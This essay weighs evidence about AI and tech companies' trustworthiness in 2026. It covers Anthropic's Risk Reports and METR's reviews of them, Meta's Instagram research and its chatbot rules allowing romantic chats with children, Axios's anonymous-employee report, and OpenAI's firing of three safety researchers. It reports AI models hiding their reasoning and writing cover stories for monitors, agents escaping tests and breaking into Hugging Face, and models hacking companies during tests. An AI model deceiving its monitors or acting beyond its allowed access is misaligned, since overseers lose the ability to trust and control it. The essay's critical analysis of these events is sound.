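Anthropic's newer promises are mostly promises to disclose things, so readers can check whether it keeps them without waiting for an emergency. It published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, within the six-month limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap that it had previously missed in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

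In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He thought Anthropic had revealed many things it could have withheld, some of them alarming. His praise carries extra weight because he had criticised the new policy, but he made it conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, could check part of this. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that the company had told the public AI was making this research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

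*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

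So the published claim matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised that its Risk Reports would be "direct, candid, and informative", and a candid report should include the company's doubt about the figure.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the policy uses a doubling of AI progress as a threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing that threshold is one of the conditions that make an outside review compulsory, so Anthropic had a reason to stay just below it. Karnofsky had criticised the old thresholds for creating this temptation, and the new policy has not removed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible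 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had raised a related problem earlier. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Even so, an insincere company would probably not have given an outside evaluator the private version and let it publish the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wishes it had removed less from the result.

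Those removals covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic cut it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, though METR could reveal that the cuts existed and how much they mattered. Most of METR's team concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Because of the cuts, readers have to take much of this estimate on trust. The estimate also can't prove that the August figure was wrong, because the two describe different months.

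Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the RSP, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was difficult to say by how much. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, because information about how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors, but a company with something to hide could use the same argument as an excuse.

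Anthropic has had even more control over some other reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their work for METR entirely. It removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may never see the most critical ones. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that formal external reviewers would be free to publish their criticism, apart from confidential information. That would be a considerable improvement if Anthropic applies the rule consistently.

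The current RSP, which took effect in July 2026, makes it harder for Anthropic to avoid the threshold by waiting for proof. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told potential investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

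Anthropic's record so far seems to justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of its promises to publish reports and let outsiders examine them, which would raise trust in those promises from 60% to 69%. Readers should still be cautious when Anthropic reports a figure just below one of its own thresholds, and should look for an outside reviewer's estimate before relying on that figure.

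## Meta's research slides and chatbot rules

A percentage in a leaked document, like Anthropic's published claim about the speed of its research, can leave out something important, such as which people it describes. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal research by Meta, then called Facebook, including a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from fewer than 150 girls, all of whom had already said they had problems with body image, although the heading sounds as if it describes all teenage girls.

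In 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Court papers released in January 2026 suggested that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had resisted some of the safeguards his staff wanted. The slide shows what some researchers found and the rules show what Meta permitted, but the court papers mostly contain employees' accounts of Zuckerberg's decisions.

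### One in three of which girls?

Facebook's researchers shared the survey with colleagues in November 2019, and Frances Haugen, a whistleblower, later revealed it. After the Journal's article, Facebook released the slides with its own comments. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the survey worked like this:

1. Instagram users aged 13 and over, in six countries, each answered six yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced a particular problem in the past 30 days. Software picked the six at random from a longer list that included loneliness and body image. The problem did not need to have anything to do with Instagram.
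2. Anyone who answered yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those problems.
3. One follow-up question asked whether Instagram had made the problem a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), by Facebook's head of research, gives the results for body image. About a third of the girls said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better, and 45.5% said it had no impact. The famous "one in three" figure represents fewer than 50 girls, including those who chose "a little worse".

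Even if Facebook had surveyed a random sample of 150 girls, the margin of error would have been about 7.5 percentage points either way. If girls were equally likely to answer "better" and "worse", a gap as large as the one between 22% and a third would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was smaller than 150 and not random.

The slide also doesn't show what share of all teenage girls felt this way. If, hypothetically, half of them had problems with body image, one in three of that half would be one in six overall. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) gives a real example of this difference. An expert for the state estimated that social media had caused a mental health concern in 21% of the children who had at least one such concern, but in one in ten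 of all children aged 11 to 17.

### Facebook's complaint about the Journal

Raychoudhury accused the Journal of mischaracterising the research, partly because it had not made clear that the figure excluded girls without body image problems. This is only partly fair. Facebook's own researchers wrote the misleading headline, and the Journal's sentence, which Raychoudhury quotes, ended by describing the slide as a summary of research about "teen girls who experience the issues". A careful reader could have worked out which girls it meant, though not how few of them there were.

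Others later repeated the headline without the Journal's qualification. The US National Academies' 2024 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* quotes it as something Facebook's researchers "frankly admitted".

Facebook explained that the researchers used shorthand because they were presenting the slides to colleagues who understood the study's limits. That is plausible, and it resembles the explanation for Phil Jones's email about hiding the decline. But some of Facebook's comments contradict the slides. In one, Facebook insists that, "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide", the researchers had not set out to measure how common these problems were. The researchers presumably knew in 2019 what they were trying to measure, whereas Facebook wrote its comments just before one of its executives appeared before a Senate subcommittee. Facebook's description of the sample and the questions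 is more useful, because those details limit what the survey can prove, regardless of what the researchers intended.

Facebook was also less cautious about results it liked. Raychoudhury warned that the research could not show what Instagram caused, but emphasised that on 11 of 12 problems, more girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. For example, 51% of the girls who had felt lonely said it helped, and 13% said it made things worse. These answers come from the same unrepresentative survey, and a survey too weak to prove that Instagram harms girls is also too weak to prove that it helps them.

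In another dispute, both sides had accurate figures. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that these teenagers made up about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 of 2,605. The Journal's percentages are better for judging how often Instagram plays a part when a teenager is suicidal, and Facebook's for judging how common this is among teenagers generally. Even 1% would be about 1,800 teenagers in New Mexico alone, where Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 between 2018 and 2024.

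Even after these corrections, the slide shows that some girls with body image problems thought Instagram made those problems worse. Facebook's researchers told their colleagues this almost two years before the public found out. The slide does not support the claim that Instagram harms a third of all teenage girls, and it can't show that Instagram caused anyone's problems. Stronger evidence about causes came out at the New Mexico trial, where the judge heard experts on both sides and found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among young people in the state.

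### Rules that allowed romantic chats with children

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), by Jeff Horwitz, described a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them.

Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child as attractive. It could not "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying", according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta's document also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules permitted romantic conversations without telling staff to encourage them.

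According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Horwitz reports that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. PC Gamer reports that Meta called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed the passages shortly before publication, but only because a reporter had asked about them. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained, inaccurately, that the company had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public.

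This rule seems unlikely to be an oversight, although mistakes can survive in a 200-page document and the chief ethicist may not have read every example, just as Sam Altman may not have read page 51 of the agreement he signed. Whoever wrote the rule allowed romance but prohibited descriptions of sexual acts, so they had evidently thought about where to draw the line. Messages from March 2024, which emerged later in the New Mexico case, also mention staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18.

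The chatbots, if anything, behaved worse than the rules allowed. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal had found them engaging in sexual roleplay with users of all ages.

### Why a rule counts for more

An approved rule is stronger evidence of how a company will behave than a research finding or a remark, because employees are supposed to follow it. Several departments had to accept the wording of Meta's rules, and contractors used the rules to judge the chatbots' answers. Outsiders could also test whether the chatbots behaved as the rules described.

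These rules also governed what Meta's own product would say. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta had decided in advance what its chatbots could say to a child, whereas a company that fails to remove a user's post may have missed it.

By contrast, nobody has to act on a researcher's slide, and managers may disagree with it or never see it. A slide is good evidence of what some employees knew, which matters if the company later claims ignorance.

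A remark is usually weaker evidence still. In July 2020, a Meta employee asked colleagues what the company was doing about adults grooming children for abuse. Fortune (2024) quotes the reply: "Somewhere between zero and negligible. Child safety is an explicit non-goal this half." The employee who replied may have been accurately reporting the company's plans, describing only one team's, or exaggerating out of frustration. Reading the plans for that half-year would be the best way to find out. If they did list child safety as a non-goal, they would be the important evidence, and the remark would add very little.

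| Evidence | What it shows most directly | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Approved rule | What the company permits | Staff may not follow it, or approvers may not have read it closely |
| Research finding | What some employees knew or believed | The study may be weak, and managers may not have accepted it |
| Remark | What one person thought or heard | The speaker may be joking, angry or misinformed |

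Which document is better evidence can depend on the question. For example, the slide is better evidence of what Facebook knew about body image in 2019 than the chatbot rules are.

Reuters presumably chose the most shocking passages from the 200 pages, but that hardly weakens them as evidence. Even a long search would rarely find permission for chatbots to romance children at a trustworthy company, just as it would rarely find an order to falsify a safety test. For a promise to protect children from harmful chatbots, a likelihood ratio of about 5 against Meta seems reasonable and would lower trust from 60% to 23%. For a promise to withhold a dangerous model, a ratio of about 1.5 seems more appropriate and would lower trust from 60% to 50%. The Instagram slide justifies a ratio of no more than about 1.1 for either promise, because a trustworthy company that studied its users' problems would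 probably also find some bad news.

### What Zuckerberg reportedly wanted

In January 2026, New Mexico released internal messages it had obtained through discovery in a child safety lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) begins by reporting that, according to internal documents, Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbots that safety staff had warned could have sexual conversations. Further down, Reuters states that the documents cited in the filing include no messages or memos written by him, though someone who read only the headline and first sentence might assume he had put his approval in writing.

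| Document | Whose account it is | What it reports about Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Message, February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults using underage characters for romance |
| Meeting summary, 20 February 2024 | A writer Reuters doesn't name | Wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", and "racier conversation" about sex for adults |
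| Messages, March 2024 | One employee telling another what managers had said | Had rejected parental controls |

The meeting summary is probably the most reliable of these, since anyone who attended could have corrected it. The account of parental controls is the weakest. An employee wrote that the managers in charge of generative AI had "pushed back stating Mark decision", so the claim had passed through at least two people. Managers who want to end an argument also have a reason to say the chief executive has already decided. An email from Zuckerberg or sworn testimony from one of those managers would be much better evidence.

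The filing does quote senior employees directly. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating underage romantic characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use for the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" These emails are good evidence that senior staff objected, but not of how Zuckerberg responded. The February message suggests that he agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage romantic characters.

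Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents". Meta had said much the same about the state's original complaint two years earlier, and as with ExxonMobil, the accusation alone should hardly change anyone's mind. Stone also said, more specifically, that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The February message supports this. But Stone relied on the same kind of second-hand account as the state, and did not address whether older teenagers could have explicit conversations. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* was more balanced, reporting both that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors and that he allegedly rejected parental controls.

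Zuckerberg most likely wanted looser rules than his safety staff did, but still wanted to keep explicit material from younger teenagers. That would fit the rules Reuters had uncovered, which allowed romance with children but prohibited describing sexual acts to them. Readers who have already counted those rules against Meta should lower their trust in the company only slightly further, by a ratio of perhaps 1.1. The messages are more useful for judging how much responsibility Zuckerberg personally bears.

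Meta had by then stopped teenagers from using its AI companions altogether while it built a new version. It announced this the week before Reuters reported on the filing.

### What the courts decided

New Mexico won its case in two stages. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The 75,000 figure needs to be read as carefully as the one in the Instagram slide, because it is a count of people rather than false statements. The judge had told jurors to count everyone under 18 who used Meta's platforms because it had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

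On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards reducing the harm. Chatbots were a small part of his ruling. He remarked on Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others had not used the chatbots as intended, and thought the company should have expected such use. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots.

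Subject to any appeal, the two decisions established that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms and that those platforms had contributed to serious harm. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court made no finding on what Zuckerberg had said or decided about chatbots.

A separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook led to a $25 billion penalty against Meta in October, according to ABC News (2026), *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Legal experts said Meta has a strong chance of getting the penalty reduced (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

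Another trial might have produced better evidence about Zuckerberg. A group of states sued Meta in federal court in California after an investigation that followed press reports, beginning with the Journal's in 2021. Zuckerberg was expected to testify, but on 26 August, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Ortutay (2026), *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Virginia's attorney general said afterwards that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public". This remains one side's accusation because the settlement ended the trial before the jury reached a verdict.

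## Unnamed employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026

Outsiders can now read the emails and messages in which Meta employees objected to the company's chatbots, but employees who worry about the newest models at OpenAI and Anthropic have often spoken to reporters anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that the two companies' internal models were becoming so powerful that "many employees no longer believe they can be safely released".

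Other outlets repeated the story within hours, often in stronger words. It appeared less than eight weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which may have affected who was willing to talk and on what terms.

### What each claim rests on

Mills cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", but they support only part of the article.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
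| Many employees doubt that anyone can release the strongest models safely | More than two dozen unnamed sources |
| Those models are hard or impossible to control in internal tests | The same sources |
| Models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them | One unnamed researcher, quoted directly |
| Executives are out of touch with the risks | "Multiple" unnamed employees of leading AI companies |
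| Development is becoming too fast to keep safe | A public post by Anthropic's alignment lead |
| Both companies have taken steps that could slow them down | The companies' spokespeople |

The quoted researcher was making a prediction. The sentence begins "If we continue trying to make models much smarter", and Mills writes that internal models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that today's models are too dangerous to release. Mills doesn't say where the researcher works.

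Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This claim has better support outside the article.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, made a similar point under their own names. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that models were becoming harder to monitor, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying much the same. A reader can therefore believe that monitoring is getting worse without relying on any unnamed source. However, the letter doesn't confirm the deliberate cover stories.

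### What two dozen people can show

With two dozen sources, Mills is very unlikely to have been misled by one disgruntled employee. The article leaves little doubt that people at both companies are having this argument.

But "many employees" is an estimate of what other people think, and Mills doesn't say how anyone arrived at it. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Twenty-five sources would be less than 0.5% of its staff even if they all worked there, and some worked at neither company. The sources know about the debates, but they may not all share the fear, and Mills reports that some insiders think the problem is fixable.

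Suppose a reporter wants to find 25 worried employees at a company of 5,000. If half the staff are worried, there are 2,500 such employees, and if only 5% are, there are 250. A persistent reporter could probably find 25 in either case, so finding them is weak evidence about how common the worry is.

Readers could learn much more from the same 25 people if they knew how many others the reporter had asked. If 25 out of 40 randomly chosen employees expressed the fear, between half and three-quarters of the staff would probably share it. If it was 25 out of 400, about 6% would. Reporters can't sample a secretive company at random, but they can say how many people they approached, how many disagreed and how many worked at each company.

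### The petition

Korbak and colleagues mention a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed, but this is not the count missing from the Axios article. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), began circulating in July. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of the 1,134, 267 were anonymous. The higher figure of 394 for OpenAI is plausible because people were still signing after 28 July.

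The Anthropic signatories, whose names anyone can look up, amount to about 10% of the company's September workforce. But the petition makes a different claim from the one in the Axios article. It asks the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI development. It does not mention whether any existing model is safe to release, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

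Signing also carried little risk. Both companies endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it along with Pachocki. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, unlike those who tell a reporter that a model is unsafe and may risk their jobs by doing so. The 394 signatures are therefore weak evidence of dissent at OpenAI.

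A few signatories went further in their comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". This named comment is close to what Mills's sources said, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories commented publicly.

The petition doesn't show how many employees disagree with it either. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who aren't on it may have opposed it, not seen it or not bothered to sign.

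### How the wording changed

Axios was the first to alter the claim. It headlined its article "models too powerful to ever release", but gave it another title in which employees "fear" the models are "too unsafe to release". The word "ever" matters a lot, because someone can think a model is unsafe in November and expect to fix it by spring.

Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined the two titles but quoted the article accurately. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) wrote that "some" employees believe the companies should never release the models. "Some" is fewer than "many", but the view is more extreme than the one in Mills's first sentence.

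Faisal (2026) dropped the word "many" in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writing that "Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe" some models can be released safely. The next paragraph of that article describes them only as "questioning" it. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) kept "many employees" but also quoted Senator Brian Schatz, who called the alarm "nearly universal". Schatz may have meant more people than the companies' staff. Mills's article describes a disagreement among insiders, so it gives no reason to think they are nearly unanimous.

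Raw Story's headline also put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks. The phrase appears in neither of Axios's titles. In Raw Story's article, it comes from a progressive news outlet's post about the report, so a reader could easily mistake a commentator's phrase for an employee's. The word "secretly" is also wrong for at least some staff. In September, Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, had posted under his own name that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

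The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) changed Mills's account in two ways that affect how a reader should judge the companies. It described the models as becoming too powerful "to use safely", whereas Mills wrote about releasing them. One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use, and anyone who supports that presumably thinks the companies can use them safely. It also said that staff "accuse management" of putting the technology race above safety. In Mills's article, staff fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which is a prediction about decisions the executives may not have made.

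By contrast, the same outlet's "more than 20 interviews" is a harmless paraphrase of "more than two dozen sources". All these versions depend on the Axios article, so they count as one report.

### What the companies have done

The employees, unlike most readers, know the executives, so their fears may be well founded. But a company's past decisions, several of which became public in 2026, are better evidence of whether it will keep a promise than those fears are.

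In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally" left its safeguards off during the test (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic said the models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. A company may need to switch off a model's refusals to find out how well it can hack, but that is a weaker excuse for switching off the monitoring.

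Other decisions count in OpenAI's favour. It paused training after the Hugging Face incident and again in September, after another escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. The cancellation is only modest evidence that OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model, because a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product and OpenAI had a cheaper one ready to launch instead.

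The models involved in the Hugging Face incident had not been released, which shows a weakness in promises about release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

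Neither reply, as Mills reports it, denies that employees have these fears. Statements that use "may" or "could" also fall short of commitments in Kirby and colleagues' sense. Anthropic's delay would be useful evidence if the company said which model it had delayed and for how long.

### When leaders have already said it

Much of what the unnamed sources told Mills was similar to what their leaders had said in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had told reporters in July that OpenAI had discussed with the White House the "need to pace" AI. In its statement on the petition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world might one day have to pace AI.

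A report that repeats such admissions should move trust much less than one that contradicts them. Suppose a company's leaders have said publicly that safety work is falling behind. To use invented numbers, an article like Mills's might then have an 80% chance of appearing if the company is trustworthy and a 90% chance if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of about 1.1 would lower trust from 60% to 57%.

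If the leaders had instead been assuring everyone that their models were under control, the chances might be 10% and 60%, a ratio of 6. The same statements from employees would then lower trust to 20%.

One objection is that executives could protect themselves by admitting to danger in general terms, so that every later leak seems like old news. Readers can guard against this by comparing specific claims. Hubinger's post was about the speed of development. Mills's sources went further, saying that some current models were "difficult, if not impossible" to control in tests, although the summer's incidents had already shown that models could escape.

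Of what the employees said, the complaint that executives are out of touch most clearly contradicts how the executives present themselves. It deserves little weight because it is a general impression, but it would deserve a lot if the employees had described a specific warning that an executive ignored.

Employees' agreement with their leaders can also be mildly reassuring. Some people suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. One Slashdot commenter mocked the line that "our next model is so amazing, it's unsafe to release it". If dozens of employees give similar warnings in private, their leaders' warnings are less likely to be pure marketing. But employees who own shares may also benefit from such marketing, and a leader who sincerely believes a model is dangerous may still release it.

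By signing the petition, Amodei and Pachocki acknowledged on the record that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the most relevant admission for a promise to withhold a dangerous model, and it suggests that a company might give in to pressure more than that its promise is insincere. Readers who have already lowered their trust because Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pause commitment shouldn't lower it again. The Axios article on its own seems to justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 against either company, which would lower trust in such a promise from 60% to 58%.

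### The October dismissals

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. After the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that the dismissed researchers had broken "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company has not said publicly which policies they broke or what information they mishandled.

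| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident | "Talking to METR was my job" | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting. She asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes. | The IT request and the email logs |
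| Balesni | Probably his contacts outside OpenAI, though the letter gives no official reason | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed | The material he shared, and his managers' replies |

Korbak's answer is incomplete, because he could have told METR something he shouldn't have even if talking to METR was his job. OpenAI's account is also incomplete. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator, but a week later *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason in a meeting and never put it in writing, so outsiders have no document to check either version against.

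The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says the company was still developing them during the investigation. Dated copies of the policies would help settle this. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done the same things. Both accounts may be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule but OpenAI enforced it only because it found them inconvenient.

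Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. He may be right, but he is inferring OpenAI's motive, and this explanation obviously favors him.

In the letter, the employees also deny a rumour that they leaked to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. Their denial carries some weight, even though leakers would also deny it, because they addressed it to committees inside OpenAI, where someone might be able to disprove it. They say they don't know who the source was, and nobody has publicly identified one.

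For OpenAI's promises to accept outside scrutiny, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 against the company seems reasonable, which would lower trust from 60% to 50%. A trustworthy company might dismiss people for real breaches of confidentiality, but it would probably explain more carefully why it had removed the main technical contact for its own outside investigators. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. If METR or another evaluator gets that access, readers can reverse most of this reduction in trust. The dismissals are very weak evidence about whether OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model.

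### Who leaks and who stays silent

An employee who thinks the models are under control has little reason to contact a reporter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees are worried. If 2% of the worried employees and 0.1% of the others talk to a reporter, the reporter will hear from 20 worried people and 4 unworried ones. Five out of six sources will be worried, although only one in five employees is.

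The worried employees may also have different aims. Some may want Congress to intervene, and others may have lost an argument at work and hope that publicity will reopen it. These motives influence which facts they pass on, but don't make what they say false.

Fear of dismissal has the opposite effect. If it made the worried employees half as likely to talk, the reporter would find only ten of them, even though nobody had become less worried. Wang warned former colleagues that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". But people who no longer dare to post under their own names may turn to reporters instead.

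On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he could say so. Three weeks later he had lost his job. OpenAI says the post and his dismissal were unrelated, but other employees can't be sure of that. An OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity in November may have had a better reason to do so than one who asked in August. But employees were never free to describe confidential models openly, so the anonymity in Mills's article doesn't show that the dismissals frightened anyone.

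People who criticize a company openly risk more than unnamed sources do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Because he gave up his job to say so, his sincerity is easier to believe than an unnamed source's, but that doesn't mean he is better informed.

An outside investigator could also hear from employees who would never contact a reporter. The Washington Post reported on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at both companies. The investigation's scope is unclear, but if investigators choose which staff to question, they could learn how many disagree with Mills's sources.

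## Comparing one company's record with its competitors'

If the Federal Trade Commission publishes what it learns, outsiders will know more about safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but probably not much more about those at Google DeepMind or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The two companies under investigation could then look worse than their competitors simply because the public knows more about them.

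Companies differ a lot in how much of their internal communication outsiders have been able to see. Lawsuits put Greg Brockman's notes and Meta's internal messages in the public record, and reporters write more about famous companies. A company that publishes test results and policies also gives outsiders more to criticize, and critics can later accuse it of breaking any promise it makes. The number of scandals a company has therefore depends on these differences as well as on how well it behaves.

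### Twenty damaging passages against one

Suppose Company A had to disclose 10,000 pages of internal messages in a lawsuit, and readers found 20 damaging passages in them. Someone also leaked 200 pages from Company B, which contain one such passage.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages disclosed | 10,000 | 200 |
| Damaging passages | 20 | 1 |
| Passages per 1,000 pages | 2 | 5 |
| 95% interval, per 1,000 pages | 1.2 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

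The interval is roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count. A looks 20 times worse by number of passages, but B looks two and a half times worse by passages per page. The data support neither ranking, because B's interval contains all of A's.

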